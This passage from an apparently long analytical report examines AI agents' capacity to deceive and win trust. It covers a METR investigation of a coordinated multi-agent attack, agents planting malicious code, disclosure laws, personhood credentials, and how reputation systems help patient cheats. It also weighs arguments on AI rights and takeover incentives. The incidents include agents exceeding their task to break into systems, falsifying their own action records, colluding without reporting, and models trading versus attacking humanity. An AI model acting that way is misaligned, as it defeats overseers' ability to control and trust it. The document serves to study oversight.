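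METR saw little free-riding, in which agents take other people's help and give none. The agents cooperated much better than most of the LLM agents in the shared-lake experiment two years earlier. But their cooperation could be explained without great social skill. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, so they could understand each other's clipped messages and had no rival owners. An OpenAI researcher said the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain situations. Agents that thought their own tasks were already lost also gave up little by helping. The incident supports the claim that copies of a single model can coordinate easily, but it provides much less evidence about agents that belong to competing companies.

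METR judged that the group achieved things no single agent could have, but there was no human group to compare it with. Arranging one would be hard, since 1,200 strangers could not read and answer messages at that speed.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few limited what they did or refused to join. But when METR searched about 1,300 transcripts, it found between three and six agents that considered telling a human, and none that tried. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. Overseers therefore cannot assume that AI systems will report each other's misconduct, at least where nobody has given them a channel for reports and a reason to use it.

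About 7% of the agents also falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. The examples METR found came from obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning was nearly always about the automatic scorer rather than human investigators, but the same ability could deceive either.

The investigation illustrates Ruth's difficulty with her council's AI auditor. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had over a thousand transcripts to review, many of them millions of words long. This was too much for them to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, do most of the reading. METR reports that the model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR found no instance of the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, and METR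 says nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where the report states otherwise.

OpenAI also had an earlier warning on 4 July, when heavy use by agents knocked out the software store. OpenAI investigated, repaired a security hole and started again with an empty store, which erased an older set of messages between agents. It restarted its experiments on 7 July. By the next evening, new agents had invented message boards again.

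### The cases compared

| Case | Time spent earning trust | What it achieved | Who noticed, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils (human) | More than two years | Control over releases; a backdoor in test versions of Linux | An outside engineer, because logins were slow |
| AISI's test | Almost none; the main attempt lasted about a day and a half | Brief access to a stranger's isolated machine; the maintainer refused the code | Outsiders who were suspicious of the code; separately, AISI's security staff, from unusual network traffic |
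| matplotlib | Very little; this was the agent's first contribution to the project | No code accepted; some readers took its side | The maintainer, from the account's profile |
| Reddit | Little beyond invented life stories | Many posters changed their minds, according to an unpublished draft | Reddit detected many accounts; members learned of the experiment after the researchers told the moderators |
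| Hugging Face | None with people; often minutes among agents | Entry into private systems; no known way of fooling the scorer | Hugging Face, which locked the agents out on 13 July |

None of the AI systems matched Jia Tan at earning a person's trust through long service. The two that tried to get a maintainer to accept their code both failed. The Reddit accounts did better, but awarding a delta carries almost no risk for a forum member, while accepting bad code can harm everyone who uses it. The documented successes with people therefore involved quick persuasion at low stakes. The Hugging Face attack also succeeded, but its agents relied on each other and on weaknesses in computer systems rather than on persuading people.

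Time is only part of the explanation. The agents in the two security tests had a task and a limited budget, and the Reddit researchers wanted answers within months. Nobody is known to have given a capable agent two years and told it to become a respected maintainer, so these cases don't show that agents can't do it.

People discovered both attempts to plant malicious code through checks that did not depend on anyone's opinion of the contributor. Freund measured how long a login took, which Jia Tan's excellent reputation could not affect. In the other case, a member of the public ran the agent's code on an isolated machine, and AISI's staff saw traffic going where it shouldn't. Much of this was luck, however. Freund was not looking for a backdoor, and AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

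### Why incident reports can't give a rate

An incident proves that something can happen. To estimate how often it happens, we also need to know how many times it could have happened and didn't, and for most of these cases nobody does. For example, nobody knows how many OpenClaw agents had their code rejected that week and did nothing about it.

AISI's report is an exception, since it counts all 122 runs. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. But those figures come from one hacking test, with open internet access and the filters off. The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind, so some of the ten bad runs may have resulted from an earlier one. The figures are almost no help in estimating how often Ruth's scheduling agent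 would deceive a family.

Published cases also leave out the attempts that nobody detected, which are likely to include the most skilful. As an invented example, suppose that agents make 100 attempts to get malicious code into projects by winning a maintainer's trust, and 40 succeed. People notice 48 of the 60 failures, because these are clumsy, but only 4 of the 40 successes. The reports would then show 4 successes in 52 attempts, a rate of about 8%, when the true rate was 40%. Reports will understate the success rate whenever successful deceptions are harder to notice than failed ones.

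Other distortions make AI look worse. A rude blog post by a human programmer would not have made the news, and people have run fake accounts on forums since forums began. Testers also look hard for misconduct by AI agents and often have a complete record of what an agent did, which nobody has for Jia Tan. A count of reported incidents therefore can't show whether machines deceive people more often than humans do.

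Better records would help. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, and that it wants companies to log them systematically and allow independent investigations of the worst. AISI is rechecking its past tests for similar behaviour that it may have missed. Such searches can find misconduct that left traces in logs, but they would not find an agent at the stage Jia Tan had reached in 2022, because all its contributions up to that point would be useful and there would be nothing to report.

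## Disclosure, proof of identity and reputation systems

Scott Shambaugh knew MJ Rathbun was software but did not know who ran it. The Reddit users who awarded deltas to AI accounts did not know they were arguing with software. Lawmakers in Europe, California and China now require some AI systems to identify themselves. Researchers have also proposed credentials that let people prove they are human, and identifiers that tie an AI agent to its owner.

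### What the European law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots, AI agents and similar systems to make sure people know they are dealing with AI by the start of the first conversation. The article also requires machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and visible labels on deepfakes. Companies that breach it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

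The Omnibus, a package of amendments, came into force on 27 July 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that it left the substance of the transparency duties alone but postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027. Those rules include the requirement for human oversight, so the duty to tell people about a machine applies at least sixteen months before the duty to have someone oversee it. Providers of generative systems already on the market also got until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks.

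Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a notice in the terms and conditions does not satisfy the article, and neither does calling the system an "assistant". One clear notice at the start is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders where users are elderly, where they may grow attached to the system, or where a misunderstanding could harm them, as in health advice or complaints handling. A system must also identify itself as AI when someone asks. On the Commission's reading, a company would break the law by offering people in the EU an agent like Gressel's, which denied being AI. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

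The duty doesn't apply where it is obvious that the system is AI. The Commission wants this exception to cover only cases that leave almost no doubt, but it accepts that trained staff who use an internal assistant need no notice. If Ruth's county were in the EU, the families would get notices and reminders from the scheduling agent. Ruth might get none, but she hardly needs one because she knows what it is. The Commission also wants agents to identify themselves at key steps to the people who instruct them, including when an agent relies on another AI system's output. This would help Ruth more, because she would learn when a reassuring report came from the AI auditor rather than a colleague.

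Several of the cases described earlier would fall outside the rule. A person who drafts messages with an AI system, reviews them and sends them herself does not have to disclose that she used AI. Workers in the scam compounds used ChatGPT this way. Messages between AI agents are exempt if they are not meant to reach a person. Systems that researchers build and use purely for science are also exempt, and one of the Commission's examples is an experiment on whether people can tell an AI voice from a human one. A European version of the Reddit experiment might therefore have been legal under Article 50, although the usual research ethics rules would still apply.

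No fine under Article 50 appears to have become public by early December 2026. Regulators have been working on other parts of the Act. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes formal requests for information that the EU's AI Office sent on 29 August. Some went to developers of general-purpose models and covered security and outside evaluations, and others went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. Four months is a short time for a regulator to finish a case, so the lack of fines is weak evidence of how strict enforcement will be.

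*Label Me This* (2026), by the law firm Jones Walker, points out that the people most responsible for fraud and impersonation are the least likely to label anything. Better enforcement wouldn't answer this criticism, but the rule can still influence ordinary companies, which have a motive to hide their use of AI if customers treat them worse for it, as players did in Dvorak's games. It is also hard for a regulator to show that a company's chatbot manipulated customers, but fairly easy to show that it broke a disclosure rule, because anyone can ask the chatbot whether it is human and write down the answer.

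### Companion chatbots in California and China

California's governor approved *SB 243* in October 2025. The law covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. An operator must give clear notice that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise believe it was. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also repeat this reminder at least every three hours, according to ETO AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*.

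The bill was originally stricter. Late amendments dropped the three-hour reminders for everyone else and replaced outside audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some of its supporters as a result, according to a California Legislature analysis. Individuals can sue for damages of at least $1,000, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. No enforcement action under the law appears to have become public by December 2026.

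In September 2026 the governor signed a second law, Adam's Law, which replaces the earlier duties towards minors. National Law Review's *NO MORE ENDLESS SCROLLING?* reports that from January 2027, operators must either determine their users' ages or protect everyone as if they were children. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child may use a companion chatbot for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot may not send push notifications or remember earlier conversations, with some exceptions on memory for users aged 16 and over. Operators must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human, flattering a child excessively or encouraging emotional dependence. Families can sue only if a child suffers actual harm, but Mondaq's *CALIFORNIA OPENS THE COURTHOUSE DOOR* reports that prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 per child for intentional violations.

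Adam's Law goes beyond disclosure by limiting what a machine may do with a child's trust after gaining it. Kirk's results suggest that the limit on flattery is better targeted than the limit on memory, because memory hardly affected how attached people became. But all of Kirk's participants were adults, and a child might respond more strongly to a chatbot that remembers details such as her dog's name.

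China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued them with four other agencies, including the police ministry, according to Latham & Watkins. Just Security reports that they cover services that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication, and that sustain an emotional interaction with the user. Ordinary customer service and question-and-answer tools are exempt. Article 19 requires a convenient way for users to leave the service, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. This may help people who are attached to a chatbot, whom a label doesn't help because they usually already know it is an AI.

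California exempts customer-service chatbots too, so Ruth's scheduling agent would probably fall outside both regimes unless the families came to treat it as a friend. These limits make sense if the aim is to protect lonely people and children, but an organisation can also come to depend on a system that nobody is fond of, and these laws don't address that.

### When people prefer the machine

A label can protect people by correcting a false belief. Someone who knows that her new online boyfriend is software will not send him money for a plane ticket. A label can also protect people by making them wary, but only as long as they trust machines less than people.

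Some evidence already suggests that this wariness can fade. Jiang's players came to prefer the labelled bots, and many of Kirk's participants chose to say goodbye to a system they knew was AI.

If people come to think that AI systems are more honest than the average stranger, the label "AI" will work like a recommendation. Scammers would then have a reason to pose as AI systems. The label also wouldn't help people tell honest AI systems from dishonest ones, since both would carry it.

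Records of a file's origin can also reduce trust in authentic content. Ashraf (2026), in *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, cites work by the US standards agency NIST in which people who saw that such a record was false or incomplete became more distrustful even of authentic content than people who saw no record. Ashraf predicts that criminals will exploit this by corrupting records on purpose, but has not tested the prediction.

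### How a person could prove that she is one

Labelling depends on the owners of AI systems being honest. The alternative is to have people prove that they are people. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, proposed a way to do this without giving up anonymity. Their co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities. Suppose that Ana wants to join an online forum for people who look after elderly relatives, and that the forum admits only real people. One way of building such a system works like this:

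1. Ana goes to an issuer, which could be a government office or another institution that the forum trusts. She shows something that a person can't easily have two of, such as a passport. Some systems scan her iris instead.
2. The issuer checks that it has not given her a credential before. Her phone creates a secret number, and the issuer signs it digitally without seeing it.
3. When Ana joins the forum, her phone combines the secret number with the forum's name to produce a code. It also produces a zero-knowledge proof, which is a mathematical demonstration that a statement is true and that reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that a recognised issuer signed the number behind the code.
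4. The forum checks the proof and stores the code. If Ana tries to open a second account, her phone produces the same code and the forum can turn her away.
5. If she joins a dating site, its name is different and so is the code. The forum and the dating site can't tell that they have the same member, and the issuer doesn't learn that she joined either.

Members can thus prove to the forum that each is a different person without revealing who they are. This resembles the intermediary Friedman and Resnick proposed. It would have made the Reddit study much harder, because the researchers would have needed to recruit a real person for every account.

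The credential shows that a person obtained it, but not that the same person is typing. Ana could let an AI agent write all her posts, or she could lend her credential to a friend or sell it. If people sold theirs for £20, a thousand accounts would cost an attacker £20,000, while today they cost next to nothing. This would stop a bored teenager and many spammers, but not an intelligence service. Criminals may not have to pay, because a gang that holds 300 trafficked workers in a scam compound also controls 300 credentials.

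Thieves could also steal credentials by taking over phones, and a corrupt official could issue them to people who don't exist. An issuer can limit the damage by making credentials expire, or by having holders confirm with a fingerprint or face scan that they still have them. Each extra check makes lending and theft harder, but it also inconveniences honest users and may require collecting more data about their bodies.

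Ashraf describes a fraud in Hong Kong in January 2024 that shows a different limit of personhood credentials. A finance employee transferred about HK$200 million after joining a video call with his company's chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of whom were deepfakes. Personhood credentials might not have stopped this, because the criminals were people and could have held valid ones. The employee needed to know whether he was talking to his boss, and he could have found out by calling her on a number he already had. Ashraf suggests that criminals will learn to intercept such calls and answer them with a cloned voice, but he has not tested this hypothesis either.

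### Objections to personhood credentials

The privacy objection is that users have to take the mathematics on trust. Ana can't inspect the software on her phone, and a faulty or dishonest version could reveal which sites she visits. The issuer also keeps some record of the people it enrolls, which would be valuable to thieves and governments. If the record contains iris patterns, people can't replace them after a leak. Privacy also creates a problem for sites, because a forum that expels a swindler can't warn the next forum which member to look out for.

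Some people would be unable to get a proof-of-identity credential. A refugee may have no passport, a homeless man may have no phone, and certain eye conditions make an iris scan impossible. This is tolerable if only a few forums ask for the credential, but if banks, employers and newspapers all ask for it, anyone without one is excluded from much of ordinary life.

Whoever issues the credentials could also abuse that power. An authoritarian government might refuse to give a journalist one, or cancel hers after an unwelcome article. Having several independent issuers would help the journalist, because she could go to another, and it would help the refugee too. But if five issuers each give everyone one credential, each person can have five. A forum could accept credentials from only one issuer, which would restore the limit of one per person but also that issuer's power. No arrangement avoids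 this trade-off entirely, though a limit of five accounts per person would still stop anyone from having a thousand.

### Identifiers for AI agents

An AI agent has an owner who could be held responsible for it, even though it has no passport. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests giving each agent a unique identifier that links its actions to its user, developer and deployer. The identifier could come with an "agent card" with more information about the agent.

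Alan Chan and colleagues developed the idea in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) and compared it to aviation. An aircraft's identifier picks out a particular Boeing 747, and investigators can also use it to learn about other aircraft of the same type. Chan and colleagues propose attaching identifiers to individual instances of a system, such as a single chat session, because one model may be running for a million customers at once. They consider identifiers most worthwhile where a system moves money or contacts people.

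Software can identify a model by its hash, a short code computed from the model's billions of numbers. Any change to the model changes the code. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that a hash cannot single out an agent, because all agents built from the same release have the same one. The paper favours identifiers that agents generate with cryptography, which are unique without any central registry. But one owner can still generate a thousand of them, so on their own they would do nothing about the easily created identities that undermine reputation.

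*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists several practical uses for agent identifiers. Investigators could use them to trace what happened after an incident, and to restrict a single harmful agent without affecting others. A business that deals only with agents could refuse any that lacked an identifier. A website that also serves people can't easily do that, because an agent without an identifier can pretend to be human. The site would have to ask its human visitors for proof too, which raises all the objections to personhood credentials again. The paper also warns that attackers could steal identifiers or use them to single out particular agents and their users.

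In its July guidelines, the European Commission said that an agent should disclose that it is AI and whom it is acting for. It suggested that the EU's digital identity wallets and proposed business wallets could hold electronic proof of who an agent is and what it is allowed to do. Article 50 of the AI Act requires only that people learn they are dealing with AI, so a court might not accept the Commission's broader reading.

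Knowing who owns an AI agent is of limited use if the owner isn't responsible for what it does. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new kind of company, the "A-corp", through which AI agents would hold and use property. The law would treat anything an agent did under the A-corp's verified identity as the A-corp's own act. The A-corp could not avoid responsibility by arguing that the agent had exceeded its authority, as an ordinary company sometimes can with an employee. The A-corp would also keep the agent away from the rest of its owner's money. This protects the owner, but it could leave victims with nothing if the A-corp has almost no assets. An A-corp would need a minimum amount of money or insurance to prevent owners from using it as a disposable identity.

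The table applies these measures to four earlier incidents. It assumes that the site required the measure and that nobody got round it.

| Case | Label saying "AI" | Personhood credential | Identifier tied to an owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils | No effect, as the attacker was apparently human | Fewer fake complaints about Collin; Jia Tan could still have joined | No effect |
| AISI's test | The maintainers know they are dealing with software | The agent cannot open a second account to praise its own code | The maintainers can alert AISI on the first day |
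| matplotlib | Little effect, since Shambaugh already knew | No effect if the project also admits agents | Shambaugh can complain to the owner |
| Reddit | Members know, and the experiment loses its point | Each researcher can open only one account | Moderators can complain to the university |

### A maintainer checks an agent

Suppose Mei maintains a free program for reading spreadsheets, and an agent offers her a change that makes it faster. The agent has an identifier, and a public registry keeps a record of its work.

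Mei's software first requests the agent's certificate, in which a registrar confirms that the agent belongs to a company called Northgate. A certificate is easy to copy, so the software also sends the agent a random number to sign with Northgate's secret key. A correct signature shows that the agent holds the key, but not that it is the same program as last week or that nobody has stolen the key.

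She then looks at the agent's record. It has made 140 contributions to 30 projects. Maintainers accepted 131 of them and later removed two because of bugs. This would be impressive for a human volunteer, but Mei should check who runs the projects, because if Northgate owns 20 of them, the agent's owner has approved most of its work. She should also check when Northgate last replaced the underlying model, because an earlier model may have done the work. The registry could avoid crediting a new model with old work by resetting the record at every update, but then hardly any agent would have a record.

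Next she considers who would be liable. Northgate is a registered company in a country whose courts she could use, and it has insurance. If the certificate had named a company founded only days earlier, she would know that suing it would be pointless.

Finally, Mei reads the code and runs it on an isolated machine. This is her only check of the change itself, and it exposed the agent in AISI's test. The other three checks help her decide how carefully to read and test the code, which is a reasonable use of them when she has 60 other proposals waiting.

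### How a good record helps a patient cheat

A reliable record protects Mei from most bad agents. Suppose that 1,000 agents want to contribute to projects like hers. Of these, 890 are honest, 100 are clumsy cheats that give themselves away within 100 contributions, and 10 are patient cheats that behave perfectly until they find something worth stealing. If Mei accepts every agent, 11% of them are cheats. If she accepts only agents with 100 clean contributions, she excludes the clumsy cheats, and 10 of the remaining 900 are cheats, or about 1.1%.

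That is a big improvement, but all of it comes from removing the clumsy cheats. The share of patient cheats has gone up from 1% to 1.1%. A hundred more clean contributions wouldn't change that share, because honest agents and patient cheats produce identical records, even if every entry in the registry is true.

Trusted agents also get more freedom. If Mei reviews every change from a newcomer, and a review catches a malicious change nine times in ten, a newcomer's attack succeeds 10% of the time. If she reviews only one in ten changes from agents with a good record, an attack by one of them succeeds 91% of the time. The more reliable the registry is, the more sense it makes for her to cut back reviews in this way, and the more useful a good record is to an attacker.

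A human attacker can do the same, as Jia Tan did, but he has to do the skilled work. In an invented example, a programmer who charges £300 a day and needs a day for each contribution would cost £30,000 for the first hundred. An agent that can do the same work for £2 each would cost £200. If honest work becomes much cheaper for machines than for skilled people, a good record stops being evidence that somebody has made a costly commitment. A more capable agent will also do better work and so earn its record faster. In the terms Mayer and colleagues use, that record is evidence of ability but only weak evidence of integrity.

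The threat of losing a good record deters cheating only while the record is worth more than the gain from cheating. If Northgate's record brings in £5,000 of future business, it has good reason not to cheat for £100. It has much less reason to stay honest if it could sell a backdoor in Mei's program for £500,000. Years of good behaviour when £100 was at stake don't show what it would do for £500,000.

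A registry could make this harder by recording how much harm each contribution could have done, so that 140 corrected spelling mistakes don't count as evidence that an agent can be trusted to handle passwords. Mei could also base her reviews on the change rather than on who offers it. She might accept small repairs from trusted agents after a glance, but fully review anything that affects security or releases, even if the agent's record is perfect. The full reviews would take a lot of her time, and she would almost never find anything wrong. Volunteers with little time to spare, like Lasse Collin, would be the most tempted to stop doing them.

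## Law, incentives and independent checks

Mei can refuse Northgate's code, but she can't stop Northgate from trying the next project. Societies leave that job to police, courts, regulators and auditors, who restrain many people more charming than themselves. A swindler may fool every customer and still go to prison because his bank kept a record of the transfers. Whether these institutions could also restrain a socially skilled AI system depends on what reason it would have to obey them, and on whether the people who check it can avoid being deceived.

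### A country to retire in

In *Prefer Law To Values*, Robin Hanson described a workshop where two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. He thought they had overlooked law, which he considered more important. Someone choosing a foreign country to retire in looks for low prices, people she likes and protection from theft and violence, and doesn't check how its inhabitants answered a survey about values.

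While robots are not vastly more capable than people, Hanson wants them to be law-abiding and otherwise as capable as possible, because that makes them better trading partners. He expects that people will later have few skills to sell and will live on what they own, like pensioners abroad. They will be safe if the law that protects them is also the law robots use to keep the peace among themselves. Presumably, if robots could seize a person's house whenever they liked, each robot would have to wonder whether its own property was next.

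*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* objects that a system that wanted people to be happy would do far more for them than one that merely traded with them. That is a good reason to want such a system, but it doesn't show that anyone can build one.

Hanson's argument may also rely too heavily on courts. According to *Trust and Cooperation*, legal scholars widely recognise that people behave well mostly because they voluntarily follow social norms, not because they fear penalties. Courts can handle their caseload because most people wouldn't rob anyone even without the threat of a penalty. If AI systems obeyed the law only when a penalty was likely, courts would have far more cases, and the AI systems might be very good at explaining away what they had done.

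Social skill creates a further problem because AI systems could persuade the people who write the law. Hanson worries that newcomers could vote to overturn it, but a persuasive system wouldn't need the right to vote. Suppose it convinces a legislature that half-empty houses should go to whoever can make the best use of them, at a price set by a tribunal. Pensioners would then lawfully lose their homes, while AI systems would lose nothing because they don't live in houses. So Hanson has to assume both that AI systems need people's law for their own disputes and that they can't rewrite the parts that matter only to people.

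In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Wei Dai rejected the first assumption. He thought merged systems would need no law among themselves, so working to preserve today's legal institutions for their use would probably be futile. His argument assumes that nearly all the powerful systems can merge, or coordinate as closely as if they had. If several rival blocs remained, they would still have a use for rules. But those rules might not protect humans, so Hanson's condition could fail even if Dai is wrong about merging.

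### Giving AI systems something to lose

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discussed a related hope that he called social integration. A charitable foundation may have strange aims and more power than its founder, but it still obeys the law and pays its staff properly, because otherwise it would be fined and lose its employees. An AI system that had to get along with others would have similar reasons to behave. Bostrom pointed out that this assumes a balance of power, since a fine can't restrain a system that could defeat whoever tried to collect it. Even where social integration works, the system uses whatever power it has for its own goals.

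In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AI systems more to lose. Today, an owner who finds that a system has the wrong goals can delete or retrain it. A system that already expects this has little reason to fear further punishment. Salib and Goldstein would therefore give capable systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as companies already can.

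Their model begins with humanity and a capable AI system that has different goals. If both attack, each gets a payoff of 1,000. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack. A peace treaty wouldn't help, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it.

But courts can enforce small bargains. Suppose the system designs a vaccine in return for computing time, and the exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 such exchanges, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking. If both expect trade to continue that long, each does better by trading than by attacking.

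Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges were needed. That is true only if the discounting is very slight. With a discount factor of δ, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If each exchange has a 1% chance of being the last, no amount of trade is worth more than 300. Salib and Goldstein stress that their numbers are only illustrative, but the proposal does depend on a long future together, which a system doesn't have if its developer replaces it every few months.

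Giving AI systems the right to sue might stop owners from deleting them at will, but it would also weaken human oversight. If a council's scheduling agent could sue over its own deletion, the council's lawyers would want solid proof that it had falsified visit records before they let anyone switch it off.

Even when trade benefits both sides, each must believe that the other sees it that way. Suppose trade is worth 6,000 to each side in the long run. A side that expects peace should trade, but a side that thinks an immediate attack is more likely than not should attack first, because that guarantees it at least 1,000. Salib and Goldstein recognise this problem and suggest that granting the rights would itself signal peaceful intentions. That would signal people's intentions to the system, but people would still have to judge the system's. If trade were worth only 4,000 to the system, it would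 do better to attack, and it would have an incentive to let people keep believing the figure was 6,000, which would be easier the better it was at winning trust.

The model also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI system that only wants to discover prime numbers and is better than people at everything. If it is short of computer chips, it may still pay people to maintain its servers, because people don't run on chips and their work frees computing time for finding primes. But if it is short of energy, its best choice is to seize the power stations, because people need energy to live and so compete with it.

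Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. In one randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict. This is encouraging, but neither side in these cases could copy itself or do without the other's labour.

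The proposal therefore assumes that AI systems would lose a lot by attacking, that people remain useful to them, and that they don't combine against people. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems any right to copy themselves freely, partly because a large group of coordinated copies could upset the incentives. They accept that rights make no difference if a system is already powerful enough to win with little loss ("We are dead either way"), but they argue that it would have to be extremely powerful. Until then, the rights would let a system buy influence as well as computing time, although they point out that a capable system could also gain power without rights, by persuading people to help it.

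### Promises to someone who can't retaliate

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that any bargain would survive a large enough change in power. They imagine a young AI system that people could still shut down. It promises that if they let it grow into a superintelligence, it will spend a good share of the universe's resources on making people's lives wonderful. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against accepting the offer.

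They expect the system to care little about promises for their own sake. On the standard account, people evolved a sense of honour because a good reputation helps them in the long run, and natural selection could produce a general dislike of cheating more easily than an instinct for cheating only when it is safe. Training an AI system is a different process, and they think it is unlikely to produce the same general dislike. The system would also have no practical reason to keep its word, because nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking it. They compare this to the last round of a repeated game, and to the European settlers who broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist.

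Even if the young system makes a promise sincerely, its successors might not keep it. Few adults feel bound by what they promised at the age of four, and a much smarter successor might take the same view of its predecessor's promises. People also couldn't tell a sincere promise from a false one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the system to a used-car dealer who is honest with mechanics and cheats everyone else. Programs like FairBot can hold each other to a deal because they can read each other's code, but people can't read an AI system well enough to do the same.

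The argument assumes that one system becomes so powerful that nobody can retaliate, and that training can't give it a lasting commitment to honesty. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that weaker systems may keep their deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people. They also acknowledge that some rulers rewarded foreign supporters generously when they no longer had to. Their argument therefore has little bearing on Ruth's agent today, because the council can still switch it off or sue its developer. But it is a strong reason not to give a system a large and permanent increase in power in return for good behaviour now.

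Salib and Goldstein would agree that nobody can enforce a promise of that size. They disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about how long people will have something to offer that a powerful system can't get more easily by force, a question nobody can settle today.

### Building obedience in

If incentives might fail, developers could try to build systems that obey the law whether or not it benefits them. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for AI agents that can do computer-based work as well as human experts and could therefore commit many of the same crimes. An earlier post, *Law-Following AI 1*, defines such a system as one that rigorously follows a set of human rules, interprets them as a lawyer would, and treats them as binding on it just as they would be on a person. It would follow the rules even if its owner wanted it to break them.

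This would be most valuable against a dishonest owner. Suppose the council's manager wants the bonus for completed visits and orders the agent to record missed ones as completed. Some human clerks would refuse, or tell a journalist. An agent that does as it is told would falsify all the records that afternoon. In government, the same obedience could let one official do what once took hundreds of willing subordinates. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want governments to verify, before giving agents official power, that they will obey the law even when ordered to break it.

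*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) explains a proposal to give AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons with full rights. Salib and Goldstein think duties can't deter a system that has nothing to lose. Deterrence is unnecessary, though, if the system obeys because of how its developer built it.

The proposal assumes that developers can instil obedience and can tell whether it will last when nobody is watching. A reader of Hanson's post asked why developers who could do that wouldn't instil other good values too. One answer is that people disagree about values but already have procedures for making laws and settling what they mean. This makes obeying the law a better goal for developers to set, but no easier to achieve. An agent that was better at legal reasoning than its overseers might also find an interpretation that permits whatever it wants to do.

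Much of what weakens oversight is also legal. The agent breaks no law by being pleasant to families who later write to their councillors, or by giving Ruth forty true explanations in a row. Schneier's *AI and Trust* suggests a broader duty for the companies and people who control AI systems, instead of for the systems themselves. Doctors, lawyers and accountants have a fiduciary duty to act in their clients' best interests. If AI companies had the same duty, exploiting a user's trust could be an offence even if the chatbot never lied to her. Schneier also wants penalties large enough to change what companies do, and publicly built models as an alternative to theirs. His approach assumes that the company still controls its system, and that someone can detect when it breaks the rules.

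### Checks inside an organisation

A bank usually doesn't let the clerk who requests a payment also approve it. This separation of duties means that a thief has to fool or bribe two people instead of one. Ruth's council could apply it to the scheduling agent. The agent would still assign carers, but the carers' phones would record when they arrived, and the finance office would pay the bonus from the phone records. The agent's account of a missed visit, however persuasive, then wouldn't affect the payment. This works only if the agent can't edit the phone records and doesn't also write the finance office's reports.

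The council could also rotate its reviewers, perhaps every three months, so that each has less time to grow fond of the agent and the agent has less time to learn which explanations satisfy her. But Ruth knows which clients really do forget visits, while a newcomer would probably have to ask the agent. Rotation would also let the agent make a new first impression every quarter, and Kirk's warm chatbots did best at first impressions. It might be better to keep Ruth and have an officer from another department review a random sample of her decisions.

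That officer need not talk to the agent. She could decide from documents, as some appeal bodies do, and so avoid being influenced by its patience and warmth. But if the agent wrote the documents, it would still influence her, since Hackenburg's systems also worked entirely in writing. She needs evidence from sources other than the agent, such as phone records and calls to clients. The maintainer in AISI's test had evidence of this kind, because a stranger had tried the code.

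AI systems can read far more than this officer can. If the council uses one as a checker, it should come from a different developer and be unable to exchange messages with the agent, and the council should test it regularly by planting false records. A person should still read some of the checker's evidence herself. The checker could point to particular records, so that she can read thirty of them instead of the checker's opinion of 3,000.

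Some legislators have tried to define what human review must involve. Under a Colorado law that applies from January 2027, people can ask for human review when an automated system contributes to an important decision against them. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, and must not defer to the system's output, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). Companies must offer this review only as far as is commercially reasonable, and a federal court has for now barred the state's attorney general from enforcing the law. It would also be hard to prove that a reviewer had deferred to the system, since one who agrees with it 99 times in 100 may be reviewing a system that is right that often. Planting errors in the system's output would show whether the reviewer was deferring.

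### Three reviewers

Organisations often deal with unreliable reviewers by adding more of them. Suppose an AI agent sends a false explanation, each reviewer has a 20% chance of believing it, and a single objection blocks it. If three reviewers err independently, the chance that all three believe it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

Now suppose that one false explanation in ten is good enough to fool everybody. Perhaps it exploits a gap in the training that all three received. To keep each reviewer's overall error rate at 20%, she must believe one in nine of the remaining explanations. The chance that all three are fooled is then

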